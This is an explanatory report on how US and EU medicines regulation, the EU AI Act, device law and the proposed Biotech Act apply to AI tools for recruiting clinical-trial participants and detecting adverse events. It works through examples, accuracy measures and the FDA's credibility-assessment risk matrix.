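# Regulatory guidance on AI for recruiting participants and monitoring safety in clinical trials

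## How trials recruit people and watch for harm, and where AI comes in

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give people a treatment under a written plan, the protocol, to learn whether it works and what harm it does. Researchers must find people who meet the protocol's entry conditions and notice quickly when a participant is harmed. Both tasks involve reviewing many medical records, and drug companies and hospitals have started to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. Medicines regulators, chiefly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in the EU, have responded with advice, drafts and statements of principle. These supplement trial laws that lawmakers mostly wrote before such tools existed.

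The sponsor of a trial is the company or institution that takes legal responsibility for it. Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation (CRO), a firm that runs parts of the trial for a fee. The investigator is the clinician responsible for the trial and its participants at one site, usually a hospital or clinic. To protect participants, an independent ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board, or IRB) must approve the trial. Many larger trials also have a data monitoring committee, made up of outside experts who review the results as they accumulate. The international standard for conducting trials is good clinical practice (GCP), set out in the guideline ICH E6, now in its third revision, E6(R3). Under E6(R3), a sponsor can hand tasks to a CRO or a software vendor but remains accountable for them, as *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*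 (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) stresses.

### Searching the records

Suppose a hospital is a site in a trial of a new heart failure drug, and one of its patients, a 64-year-old woman, might qualify. The sponsor has written the eligibility criteria, which might require a certain level of heart function and exclude people with a recent stroke or serious kidney disease. The regulator and an ethics committee have cleared the protocol. The hospital now begins pre-screening, which means searching records for people who may qualify, before consent and formal eligibility checks. Traditionally, a coordinator does this by reading charts.

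FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. It helps to separate pre-screening tools into four kinds, because they fail in different ways.

Rule-based software applies conditions that a person wrote down, such as "age over 18 and a diagnosis code for heart failure", and that anyone can inspect. It works well when the information is in a structured field, such as a laboratory value, but badly when it is in a doctor's letter. MatchMiner, an open-source tool from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, uses structured data from the DNA sequencing of patients' tumours to link them to cancer trials. But a cancer patient usually needs a trial when the disease progresses, and in routine practice progression is recorded only in the free text of a radiologist's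 report, as *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* explains.

Developers build a prediction model by giving an algorithm past cases with known answers. The algorithm, rather than a person, produces the rule by fitting a formula that reproduces those answers as well as it can. The model typically outputs a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a patient counts as a likely match. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies from 2018 to mid-2024 and found models ranging from logistic regression to large ensembles of decision trees. About 73% of the studies used some form of machine learning, and the others relied on rules.

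A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text, and it takes in free text and produces more of it. Given a clinic letter and a protocol, it can judge whether the patient meets each criterion and give a reason. Wójcik and colleagues report that TrialGPT, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health developed, was correct on 87.3% of individual criteria and cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study. But a patient has to meet every criterion to be eligible. If errors were independent and a trial had ten criteria, all ten judgements would be correct for only about a quarter of patients (0.873 to the tenth power is 0.26). The true share is likely higher, because errors probably cluster in hard cases. Language models also hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in the record.

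Agents are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, which is roughly how the FDA defines "agentic AI". Most are built around a language model. An agent might query the record system, open the relevant notes, fill in the screening log and draft a message to the coordinator. The new risk is that the agent acts on an early mistake before anyone has looked at it.

Any of these tools can search in either direction. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* distinguishes a search that starts from one patient and returns suitable trials from a search that starts from one trial and returns suitable patients. The hospital in this example starts from the trial, and its tool flags the woman's record.

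### From the flag to follow-up

A flag does not establish that a patient is eligible, so Wójcik and colleagues recommend that a coordinator check each flagged patient against the source record before entering the name in the screening log. The investigator or a trained colleague then explains the trial to the patient and asks for informed consent, using a form that the ethics committee has approved. Even if a language model helped put the form into plainer words, a person should still answer the patient's questions and obtain the signature.

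Once she has consented, the site runs the trial's own tests and the investigator decides whether she is eligible. Under GCP, the investigator cannot delegate that decision to software. Investigators delegate tasks to people and record each delegation in a log, and the software is a tool used by someone on that log.

If a pre-screening tool misses an eligible patient, the trial loses a recruit and usually nobody finds out. If it flags an ineligible patient and the later checks also fail, the site enrolls someone who should not be in the trial, which inspectors treat as a major protocol deviation. Sites could overlook the missed patients because that mistake is harder to see. Misses may be more common among patients with sparse records, which would skew the trial population as well as shrink it.

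Sometimes a model's output itself becomes an entry criterion. Ruihao Huang, an FDA reviewer speaking in a personal capacity, describes one case in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Drug Development and Regulation*. A drug had missed its main goal in a phase 2 (mid-stage) trial, in which patients on placebo improved unexpectedly. The sponsor trained an isolation forest model on symptom scores from that trial and from several trials of another drug for the same condition. The model gives each patient an "anomaly score", which measures how easily that patient's pattern of symptom scores separates from everyone else's. The sponsor wanted to exclude patients above a cut-off from both of its planned phase 3 trials, the large ones meant to support approval. When it applied the cut-off to the phase 2 data, the drug's effect looked larger.

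The FDA suggested using the criterion in only one of the two trials. It had doubts about how well anyone could explain the model and how far the results would generalise, and it wanted the "anomalous" patients in at least one study. The caution seems right because this model would have changed the population for which the trial could show a benefit, whereas an ordinary pre-screening tool affects who is invited.

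After enrolment, the woman is assigned at random to the drug or a comparator. The investigator is responsible for her medical care in the trial and can stop her treatment, and she can withdraw at any time. Follow-up visits may be weeks apart. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes tools that check for early signs of trouble between visits by analysing data from wearable devices, laboratories and health records. Other tools track whether participants take their doses. The FDA has also described a hypothetical trial in which a model alone determines who can go home after dosing and who must stay in hospital for observation. The example appears in *Artificial Intelligence in Drug & Biological Product Development* (2025), the slides from a workshop that the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) held with the agency.

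Meanwhile, the data monitoring committee, if the trial has one, compares the treatment groups at intervals. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, and the sponsor then decides what to do.

### From a clinic note to the regulator

Three weeks after her first dose, the woman faints at home and spends two nights in hospital. At her next visit, a nurse types "passed out, admitted, blood pressure low" into her notes. Her fainting is an adverse event, which means any harmful medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the drug caused it.

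Somebody at the site has to recognise the event in the note and enter it in the trial's own records. The investigator then judges whether it is serious, meaning that it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect or something of similar medical importance. A headache can be severe without being serious in this sense. The faint is serious because she was admitted to hospital, so the investigator reports it promptly to the sponsor, with an opinion on whether the drug could have caused it.

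Safety physicians at the sponsor, or at a CRO working for it, judge for themselves whether the drug caused the event. They also check whether the reaction is unexpected, meaning that the drug's reference safety information does not already describe it. If the event is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug, the sponsor must send the regulator an expedited safety report within a fixed number of days. Other events reach the regulator later, in periodic summaries. The sponsor also warns investigators at other sites, and the data monitoring committee can see whether faints are more common in one treatment group. If the regulator is worried enough, it can require changes to the trial or halt it.

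AI can be used at each handover. At the site, a rule can raise an alert when a laboratory value crosses a limit, and a language model can search notes for events that nobody entered in the trial records. At the sponsor, a trained model can rank incoming reports by urgency while a language model drafts the case narrative, the short medical history that accompanies a report. Across the trial, statistical models can look for clusters that no single investigator would see. An agent could in principle link these steps and submit a report, but Wójcik and colleagues advise against autonomous action on safety reporting and would limit AI to sorting and prioritising cases under medical review.

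The evidence for safety tools is thinner than for recruitment tools. Wójcik and colleagues rated the maturity of the evidence on a scale from 0 to 8, which they devised and have not validated. Recruitment and eligibility tools scored 6 and safety surveillance scored 4, largely because the safety evidence comes from offline tests on reports about medicines already on the market. Hussein Ezzeldin, a senior policy adviser at the FDA, told an industry meeting in June 2026 that AI models are good at patterns but "not good at finding rare events" (Eglovitch, 2026, in *DIA*). In safety work, the rare reaction is often the one that matters most. A miss at the first step is also the hardest to repair, because the sponsor's physicians can't assess a faint that nobody picked out of the nurse's note.

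### Three measures of accuracy

A tool's measured performance depends on which mistakes are counted. In an invented example, a tool searches 1,000 patient records, and 50 of the patients actually qualify.

| | Qualifies | Does not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the record | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Tool does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool finds (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged (855 of 950, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases (only 45 of 140, or 32%), so about two in three of the flags the coordinator checks will be wrong. The calculations are the same for a safety tool, but the cases are notes that describe an adverse event and the non-cases are notes that don't.

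Positive predictive value falls as true cases get rarer, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the same 50 patients were spread among 10,000 records, a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity would raise 995 false flags alongside 45 true ones, giving a positive predictive value of about 4%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not reflect this fall. It is 90% in the table, where a useless tool that flagged nobody would score 95%.

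Yin and colleagues pooled the published results and found a sensitivity of 0.91 for tools that screen individual patients and 0.70 for tools that identify groups of potential participants. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 0.52 to 0.84, and at the low end those tools would miss nearly half of the people they should find.

### How widely trials use these tools

The best survey of companies is already old, with responses from May to August 2024. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university research group, collected 302 of them. *The Adoption and Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* reports that, on average across 36 trial activities, 36.9% of respondents were not yet using AI, 30.3% were starting or piloting it, 22.1% had partly implemented it and 10.7% had fully implemented it. "Fully" meant using AI in most trials through a repeatable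 process. *New Insights On the Impact of AI-Enabled Solutions* (Getz, 2025) presents the 10.7% as a share of companies, but it is safer to read it as an average over activities, because adoption varied so much between them. About 52% of respondents reported at least partial use for identifying diverse patient populations, and 48% for patient narratives. Respondents estimated that AI saved 45% of the time spent on enrolment assessments, but two-thirds of the companies had low confidence in the data behind the tools.

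Use has almost certainly grown since then, though by how much is unclear. The FDA's drug centre received over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. An FDA official told the meeting Eglovitch covered that the drug and biologics centres together had received more than 1,000 by June 2026. The official said companies use AI in clinical trials to establish endpoints, select patients and predict outcomes. These counts probably miss much of the relevant software, since a tool that only helps a hospital search its charts may never appear in a submission. EMA's *2024 AI Observatory report* (2025) includes patient selection and adverse event detection among the uses that regulators in Europe have discussed.

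Figures from trial sites are scarce. *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and management of gynecologic cancer* cites a study in which 13% of sites running gynaecological cancer trials had built AI into screening. Official figures may also understate how much staff use AI. Wójcik and colleagues suspect that the most common failure may be unsanctioned use, such as a coordinator pasting part of a patient's notes into a public chatbot and leaving no trace.

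The research literature is large, but much of it has not reached practice. Of the studies that Yin and colleagues reviewed, only 45% applied a tool to an actual trial, 77% were retrospective and 14% addressed bias. Better matching also does not fill a trial by itself. *From matching to facilitation* reports that fewer than 5% of adult cancer patients worldwide join a trial, a share that has barely changed in two decades, and argues that matching accuracy is no longer the main obstacle.

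### Who the regulators are, and how much their documents bind

The FDA oversees trials of new medicines in the US and decides whether companies may sell them. In the EU, national authorities such as Sweden's Medical Products Agency authorise trials in their own countries, while the EMA coordinates their network and evaluates applications to market medicines across the Union. Massella, Dri and Gramaglia (2022) wrote about such trials from inside the Italian authority in *Regulatory Considerations on the use of Machine Learning based tools*, so a sponsor may well face questions about its model there before the EMA sees any results. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings regulators and industry together to agree common technical guidelines, including GCP. ICH guidelines take effect through each region's own adoption process.

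What these bodies publish differs a good deal in force:

- Law binds. It includes statutes and the regulations under them, such as the FDA's rules on safety reports and the EU Clinical Trials Regulation, which was fully in place from 2025. Breaking it can bring penalties.
- Final guidance sets out how a regulator thinks a company can comply with the law. A company may take another route if that route also satisfies the law, but it should expect to explain itself.
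- Draft guidance is a proposal for public comment, and the regulator may still change it. The FDA's January 2025 document on AI in drug development has this status.
- A reflection paper is the EMA's way of setting out its thinking on a subject where knowledge is still moving. The agency's paper on AI is "not to be considered a regulatory guidance document", in the words of Gabriel Westman, head of AI at the Swedish authority, in Westman's *AI in clinical trials*. Commenters had asked for more prescriptive detail than the format allows, and an EMA working party has planned separate guidance on AI in clinical development and in drug safety monitoring.

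A sponsor therefore cannot treat AI guidance with little or no legal force as permission to relax safety reporting. If a tool loses a report of a serious adverse event, the reporting law still applies in full.

An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and the FDA has done so in new public documents since November 16. The FDA (2026) states that existing guidance stands as written and that the order creates no new requirement for sponsors. This report uses "AI", as do the existing guidance and European documents.

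## Deciding which rules apply to a tool

The rules that apply to an AI tool depend mostly on its use in the trial, and much less on its technology. A hospital might use the same language model to search charts for possible participants and to find adverse events in clinic notes. Regulators would treat these as separate uses with separate risks. Trial law applies to both, but the sponsor also has to work out whether the regulators' AI guidance covers each use, whether the tool is a medical device and, in Europe, whether the AI Act applies.

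Four tools make useful test cases:

- a record search that suggests candidates to a coordinator
- a model that alone decides who is eligible
- a model that codes adverse events, for example by turning "passed out" in a nurse's note into the standard term "syncope"
- a model that decides which participants stay in hospital for observation

### What the FDA draft covers

The main US document is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI models that produce information or data to support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. For these models, the FDA recommends seven steps to establish that the output is credible enough for how it will be used.

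The FDA uses "regulatory decisions" to mean both its own rulings on applications and the actions companies take to comply with its rules, such as those on investigational drugs. A model's output can therefore be in scope even if the company never submits it. Deciding whether an adverse event needs an expedited safety report seems to count as an action taken to comply.

The FDA leaves drug discovery out of the draft. It also leaves out AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, resource allocation and writing regulatory submissions. This second exclusion does not cover a tool that affects patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results, even if the company calls it a workflow tool.

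In a footnote, the FDA also excludes human subject protections, chiefly informed consent and ethics review, from the draft's scope. It adds that developers should still consider them and refers readers to its existing regulations. Those regulations remain binding, but the draft doesn't explain how they apply to AI. For example, a model may already have read the whole record of the woman with heart failure before anyone at the hospital speaks to her. The draft doesn't address whether the hospital should have told her, or whether the ethics committee should have reviewed the search.

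### Whether a recruitment tool falls inside the draft

The FDA gives six examples of AI uses that support regulatory decisions. Recruitment isn't among them, although the agency describes the list as incomplete.

The argument for leaving a pre-screening tool outside the rules is that it does clerical work, sorting charts so that a coordinator reads those of likely candidates first. People still check every flag and decide eligibility, and the tool's output never enters the trial data. A poor tool slows recruitment, which mainly affects the sponsor.

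The argument for including it depends on the condition about reliable results. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital qualify for a trial. Sixty have full records, and the tool finds 90% of them. The other 40 have sparse records, and it finds only half. The tool therefore flags 54 patients with full records and 20 with sparse ones, so patients with sparse records make up 40% of eligible patients but only 27% of those flagged. Suppose also that the drug prevents 10 hospital admissions per 100 patients with full records but only 2 per 100 with sparse ones, perhaps because the second group is sicker. The true benefit across all eligible patients is 6.8 admissions prevented per 100. If all the flagged patients join, the trial's estimate will tend to be about 7.8.

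The comparison between treatment groups is still sound, because chance alone decided who received the drug, but the tool has changed the population that the result describes. The draft covers the tool only if "reliability" is read broadly enough to include that change. The FDA's doubts about the anomaly score suggest some concern about this kind of problem.

A search tool that supplements a coordinator's usual ways of finding candidates is probably outside the scope of the draft guidance. That could change if the tool becomes the only way into the trial, because nobody would see the patients it misses, or if staff begin to rely on it to apply an exclusion that protects patients, such as a recent stroke. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure about scope to ask early. A sponsor that decides not to ask should still write down why it considers the tool out of scope, ideally with figures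 on which patients the tool misses.

### The EMA's two triggers

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) covers a medicine's whole life, from discovery to monitoring after approval, and does not exclude AI used for operational efficiencies. The agency's scrutiny rises with the risk. A system has "high patient risk" if it affects patient safety, and "high regulatory impact" if it substantially affects a regulator's decision.

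A tool can meet one condition without the other. A model that sets doses in a small early trial may endanger participants even if no approval decision depends on it. A model that uses scans to measure a pivotal trial's main outcome might harm no participants, but its errors could lead a regulator to approve a drug that doesn't work.

The EMA's 2023 draft used the term "high risk", but by the time the agency finished the paper, the AI Act had given that term a legal meaning. *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML in drug development* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the agency replaced the term for this reason, in a revision that also took in 1,342 comments from 66 stakeholders. The change matters in practice because a model may pose a high patient risk in the EMA's sense without being a high-risk system under the AI Act.

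Any AI used in a trial must meet the applicable GCP requirements, whatever its risk. If a use may meet either condition and the EMA has not already qualified the method (formally accepted it for that use), the EMA would probably regard the full model architecture, development logs and training data as part of the trial's records. The sponsor should expect authorities to ask for them, possibly when it applies to run the trial, during a GCP inspection or when it applies to market the drug.

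The EMA paper's section on clinical trials covers GCP, medical devices and data analysis, but does not mention pre-screening. The paper discusses patient selection under precision medicine, where AI helps match a treatment to an individual. In that context, the EMA treats any application that bears on who should receive an approved drug, or at what dose, as high in both patient risk and regulatory impact. An ordinary record search is very different from such an application, but an anomaly score that shapes the trial population is much closer, because the description of the drug's approved use might later have to refer to the score.

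Safety tools also don't fit neatly into the paper's structure. The EMA discusses the handling of adverse event reports in its section on medicines already on the market, where it accepts a flexible approach and allows models to keep learning as they classify reports. It does not accept continuous learning for data analysis in pivotal trials. A sponsor that moves a model from its post-marketing department into a trial cannot assume that the same flexibility applies.

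The EMA also limits the paper to models built through machine learning, including ones as simple as a logistic regression. A filter whose rules a person wrote appears to fall outside the paper's scope, though GCP still applies to it as it does to other trial software. The FDA's definition of AI doesn't explicitly set this limit, so in the US it could be unclear whether the same filter counts as AI.

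### When the tool is a medical device

In the US, a medical device is, roughly, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease that does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. Software can meet this definition. The FDA looks at the intended use, which it can infer from the maker's claims and from how the maker designs and distributes the product. US law excludes some software from the definition, including programs for hospital administration. It also excludes certain decision-support software for clinicians, if the clinician can review the basis of each recommendation and does not have to rely on it. The FDA put device status outside the scope of its AI draft and refers companies to its separate guidance on digital health.

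In the EU, whether an AI tool is a medical device depends on the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) or its counterpart for laboratory tests and other in vitro diagnostics (IVDR). The EMA notes that AI systems may be devices when people use them for the "clinical management of an individual patient", but it has no power to decide whether a particular tool is one. The manufacturer decides first, and national device authorities can challenge that decision.

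By these tests, a record search for trial candidates is probably not a device in either place, because its purpose is to find people for research. The tools at Dana-Farber search radiology reports for cancer progression to alert a doctor that a patient may need a trial. But if a vendor sold the same output as a way to detect progression, it would start to look like a diagnostic product. A model that determines whether a participant goes home after a dose is probably a device in both places, because it directs that person's medical care.

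If the device has no approval, the trial may also count as a study of the device. The US rules on investigational devices, in part 812 of the FDA's regulations, depend on risk. When a device could seriously harm participants, the sponsor generally needs the FDA to approve an investigational device exemption, in addition to approval from the ethics committee. For a lower-risk device, the committee's approval and a shorter list of duties are usually enough. The sponsor makes the initial risk judgement, but the committee can disagree. In the FDA's hypothetical trial, a wrong answer from the model could leave someone at home during a life-threatening reaction, so calling the device lower-risk would be hard to justify.

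In the EU, the device part of a trial may count as a clinical investigation under the MDR or a performance study under the IVDR. Many of these need their own authorisation, so the sponsor may have to go through one procedure for the drug and another for the software. A CE mark shows that a product meets EU requirements for sale, but the EMA warns that a CE-marked device may have to meet further requirements before a trial can use it, to protect participants and keep the results sound. For example, a manufacturer may have tested its model on ordinary hospital patients and have no evidence about people taking an experimental drug.

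### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law across all sectors. It puts most duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and some on deployers, who use them. It also applies to providers outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). A US company that sells a screening tool to a hospital in Milan is therefore a provider under the Act.

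The EU AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Shortly before the Act entered into force in August 2024, Citeline's *AI Used In Drug R&D Likely Exempt From Tough EU AI Rules* reported that EFPIA, the trade body for research-based drug companies in Europe, had concluded that companies using AI to discover and develop drugs would probably not have to comply. This seems right for a model that a sponsor builds for its own trial.

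The Act's research exemption is harder to apply to commercial products. A record-search tool sold for both trial matching and routine care was not developed solely for research, and neither was a general-purpose chatbot. The Act also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A trial that uses an unfinished model on patients might count as real-world testing.

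Among systems that are not exempt, the heavier duties apply only to those the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that put a system in this class. It includes "recruitment", but only in the sense of hiring workers. It also covers emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities on who can receive essential services such as healthcare. Recruiting people for a drug trial does not fit easily under either of these last two uses.

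Annex I is the more likely route to high-risk status under the AI Act. It lists EU product laws, including both device regulations. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. Whether a trial tool is high-risk therefore depends largely on how device law classifies it.

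In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, so no trial tool has to meet them yet. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption may not last long for a model that its vendor updates often. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, so public hospitals may need to check this date.

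The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only makes a service faster or more convenient does not count. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A scheduling module inside a monitoring device could therefore fall outside the high-risk class, but an alarm module could not.

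Device makers wanted lawmakers to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements through device law alone, but only machinery got that treatment. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) calls the deal "not the outcome MedTech Europe sought". The question is still open, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the device regulations, would also move devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. For high-risk products in Section B, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps only a few of the Act's articles in force, and the detailed requirements must come through the product's own law.

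In the meantime, the Commission can lift particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to meet both sets of rules without duplicating work.

Some provisions apply even to a tool that is not high-risk. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, which for a hospital would include the coordinators who read the tool's flags. The Digital Omnibus also extended a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health data, to find and correct bias. It previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. A hospital can now use it to check whether a screening tool misses more patients from some ethnic groups, if the data are strictly necessary and the required safeguards are in place. The provision does not require the hospital to run this check.

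### What the proposed Biotech Act would add

None of the binding rules so far deals specifically with AI in drug trials, but the European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would do so. The text, which the Council of the EU has published, would add Article 27e to the Clinical Trials Regulation. A sponsor that plans to use AI in a trial would have to weigh the benefits and risks for patient safety and for the robustness of the data. It would also have to state in the protocol what the AI is for and describe the process in which the trial uses it. The EMA would write guidelines that sponsors would have to take into account.

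This trigger is much wider than any in the current guidance because Article 27e has no risk threshold and no exception for operational efficiencies. A sponsor that plans a record search at its sites would have to mention it in the protocol, even if a coordinator checks every result. But the duty depends on what the sponsor plans. If a hospital already runs its own matching tool across all its trials, the sponsor may not know about it, and it is unclear whether Article 27e would apply.

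The relationship with the AI Act is also unclear. The EU's data protection authorities raised this in a joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026), and recommended that lawmakers state in the article itself that its duties apply in addition to the AI Act's. They describe the planned EMA guidelines as non-binding. They also want the EMA to work with them on the parts about personal data, because AI in trials can have significant consequences for the people whose data it uses.

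According to the same opinion, EU countries already have to check that a trial application complies with data protection law, but they have no common procedure for doing so. In some countries the ethics committee or the medicines authority makes the check, while others require formalities with the data protection authority. A sponsor that wants to run the same pre-screening search of records in five countries may therefore have to explain it to different kinds of bodies, which may not ask the same questions.

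Two other parts of the proposal could affect AI tools. Sponsors could file a single application for a study that combines a drug trial with a test of an unapproved device, which would simplify the double procedure described above. The Commission could also set up regulatory sandboxes, in which selected trials could depart from some of the usual rules, including those on recruitment, consent and safety reporting, for a limited time and under supervision. The EDPB and EDPS insist that data protection law should continue to apply in full inside a sandbox.

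Sponsors have time to prepare. A notice from the Council of the EU (2026) scheduled talks on the trial amendments for 9 and 10 July 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive* reports that work on the regulation would continue under the Irish presidency, which began that month. The law firm Alston & Bird expects adoption in late 2027 or 2028. However, the current proposal would apply just 20 days after publication. A trial that starts in 2027 could still be running when the new rules take effect, and the EDPB and EDPS have asked for a longer transition or an exemption for ongoing trials from the new data protection rules.

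### Trials outside the US and the EU

The medicines regulators of the UK, Japan, China and Canada belong to ICH, and the World Health Organization (WHO) takes part as an observer. A multinational trial therefore starts from much the same GCP standards in each country. GCP does not determine whether a tool is a medical device or what a national authority expects of AI. Sponsors have to check both points in each country, and an answer from the FDA or the EMA does not bind other regulators.

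### Four tools under each set of rules

The table applies the wording of each document to the four test cases. An authority could take a different view of a particular product.

| Tool | FDA draft | EMA paper | Medical device | EU AI Act | Proposed Biotech Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record search that suggests candidates | Probably outside, unless its misses skew the results | Usually neither trigger | Probably not | Probably not high-risk | Covered if the sponsor plans its use |
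| Model that alone decides eligibility | Inside | High patient risk, and often high regulatory impact | Possibly | High-risk if it is a device that needs outside assessment | Covered |
| Model that codes adverse events | Inside in most cases | High regulatory impact if errors could change the safety findings | Probably not | Probably not high-risk | Covered |
| Model that decides who is monitored in hospital | Inside (the FDA's own example) | High patient risk | Probably | Probably high-risk from August 2028, unless the research exemption applies | Covered |

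The model that alone decides eligibility conflicts with GCP, whichever of these documents apply, because the investigator can't delegate that decision to software. A sponsor could keep the model and have the investigator confirm each result, but this would change little if the investigator spent only a couple of seconds on each one. It is unclear whether the model is a medical device. Choosing people for research is not treatment, but excluding a patient because of a predicted dangerous reaction is a medical judgement about that patient.

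A sponsor would be wrong to treat adverse event coding as an operational efficiency, even though it looks like the most clerical of the four. Suppose the model codes the faint in the earlier example, recorded as "passed out", as "fatigue", which is already in the drug's reference safety information. The unexpected reaction then appears expected, and the sponsor may not send an expedited safety report. The FDA's examples of AI that supports regulatory decisions include processing adverse event reports after approval, and the same work presumably matters at least as much during a trial. In the EMA's paper, AI that transforms trial data is part of the statistical analysis, and coding plausibly fits that description. The tool is probably neither a medical device nor a high-risk system under the AI Act, since it processes a record after the event and does not direct anyone's care. The existing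 rules on GCP and safety reporting matter most for it.

### How far oversight should reach

Drug companies generally want narrow oversight of AI in development, and would rather answer to medicines regulators than to AI authorities. In EFPIA's reading of the AI Act, the EMA would oversee AI in drug development. A good argument for this is that medicines regulators already inspect trials and can refuse data they do not trust, whereas the AI Act deals mainly with products that companies sell or put into use. A second layer of rules might add paperwork without helping regulators find more errors. In *Strengthening Europe's biotechnology ecosystem through a competitive and coherent Biotech Act*, EFPIA supports the proposed trial reforms and asks for coherent and predictable rules.

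DIGITALEUROPE (2026), the technology industry's trade association, asks more specifically that lawmakers avoid broad duties to disclose AI in trials where its use neither puts patients at risk nor has high regulatory impact. Patient risk and high regulatory impact are close to the EMA's own two triggers, so the association is in effect asking lawmakers to add the threshold that Article 27e currently lacks.

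By contrast, the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, want the new trial duties to add to the AI Act, not replace it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, shares some of the industry's concerns. It asks for simple and predictable rules on AI in trials, but also stresses the importance of human decision-making (EESC, 2026).

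The problem with a threshold is that the sponsor would apply it. If a sponsor decides that its recruitment tool carries no risk and so does not disclose it, neither the regulator nor the ethics committee gets a chance to disagree. This matters most in recruitment, where it is hard to see whom a tool has missed. The research exemption creates a similar problem. A tool can fall outside the AI Act because it is for research, and outside the FDA's draft because it is for efficiency. The draft also does not cover human subject protections, the part of the law most concerned with the people the tool screens.

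The industry has a strong case against heavy documentation for every minor tool, but a much weaker one against what Article 27e would require in the protocol. For a simple record search, that might be a paragraph on the tool's purpose and who checks its output. A reasonable compromise would be to require that paragraph for every tool and request model architecture and training data only for uses that meet one of the EMA's triggers. The EMA's future guidelines could make that distinction, and Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that EU regulators plan to align their AI guidance with the Biotech Act.

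## Rating the risk and planning the validation

Once a sponsor decides that a tool falls within the FDA's draft guidance, it has to work out how much evidence the tool needs. The FDA bases that amount on the harm a wrong output could lead to. It recommends a seven-step credibility assessment in which the sponsor defines a question, defines the model's context of use (its specific role and scope in answering the question), rates the risk, writes a plan, carries it out, reports the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

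The draft is still pending, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the departure of senior officials has made the pace of the agency's AI work uncertain. Even so, the draft is the most detailed guide sponsors have to what FDA reviewers are likely to ask.

### Steps 1 and 2: the question and the context of use

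The FDA explains the early steps with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. Data from those trials showed that some participants were at low risk, so the sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants and let them go home after dosing.

In step 1, the sponsor writes down the question of interest, which is the specific decision or concern the model will help address. For Drug A, the question is which participants are at low enough risk to go without inpatient monitoring. The sponsor leaves the model out of the question because other evidence, such as laboratory tests or earlier trials, might also help answer it.

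At step 2 the sponsor describes the context of use in detail, including the model's role and scope. The Drug A model's role is to sort participants into a high-risk and a low-risk group using their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Its scope depends on what else counts in the decision, and here the model alone determines who goes home. A vaguer description, such as "supports safety monitoring", would make the next step impossible because nobody could tell how much depends on the model's output.

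### Step 3: the risk matrix

At step 3 the sponsor rates model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is how much the model's output counts in the decision relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The FDA combines the two ratings in a matrix, in which model risk rises from low to high as either rating rises.

The model risk for Drug A is high because both model influence and decision consequence are high. Model influence is high because the model's output alone determines whether a participant is sent home. Decision consequence is high because a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment.

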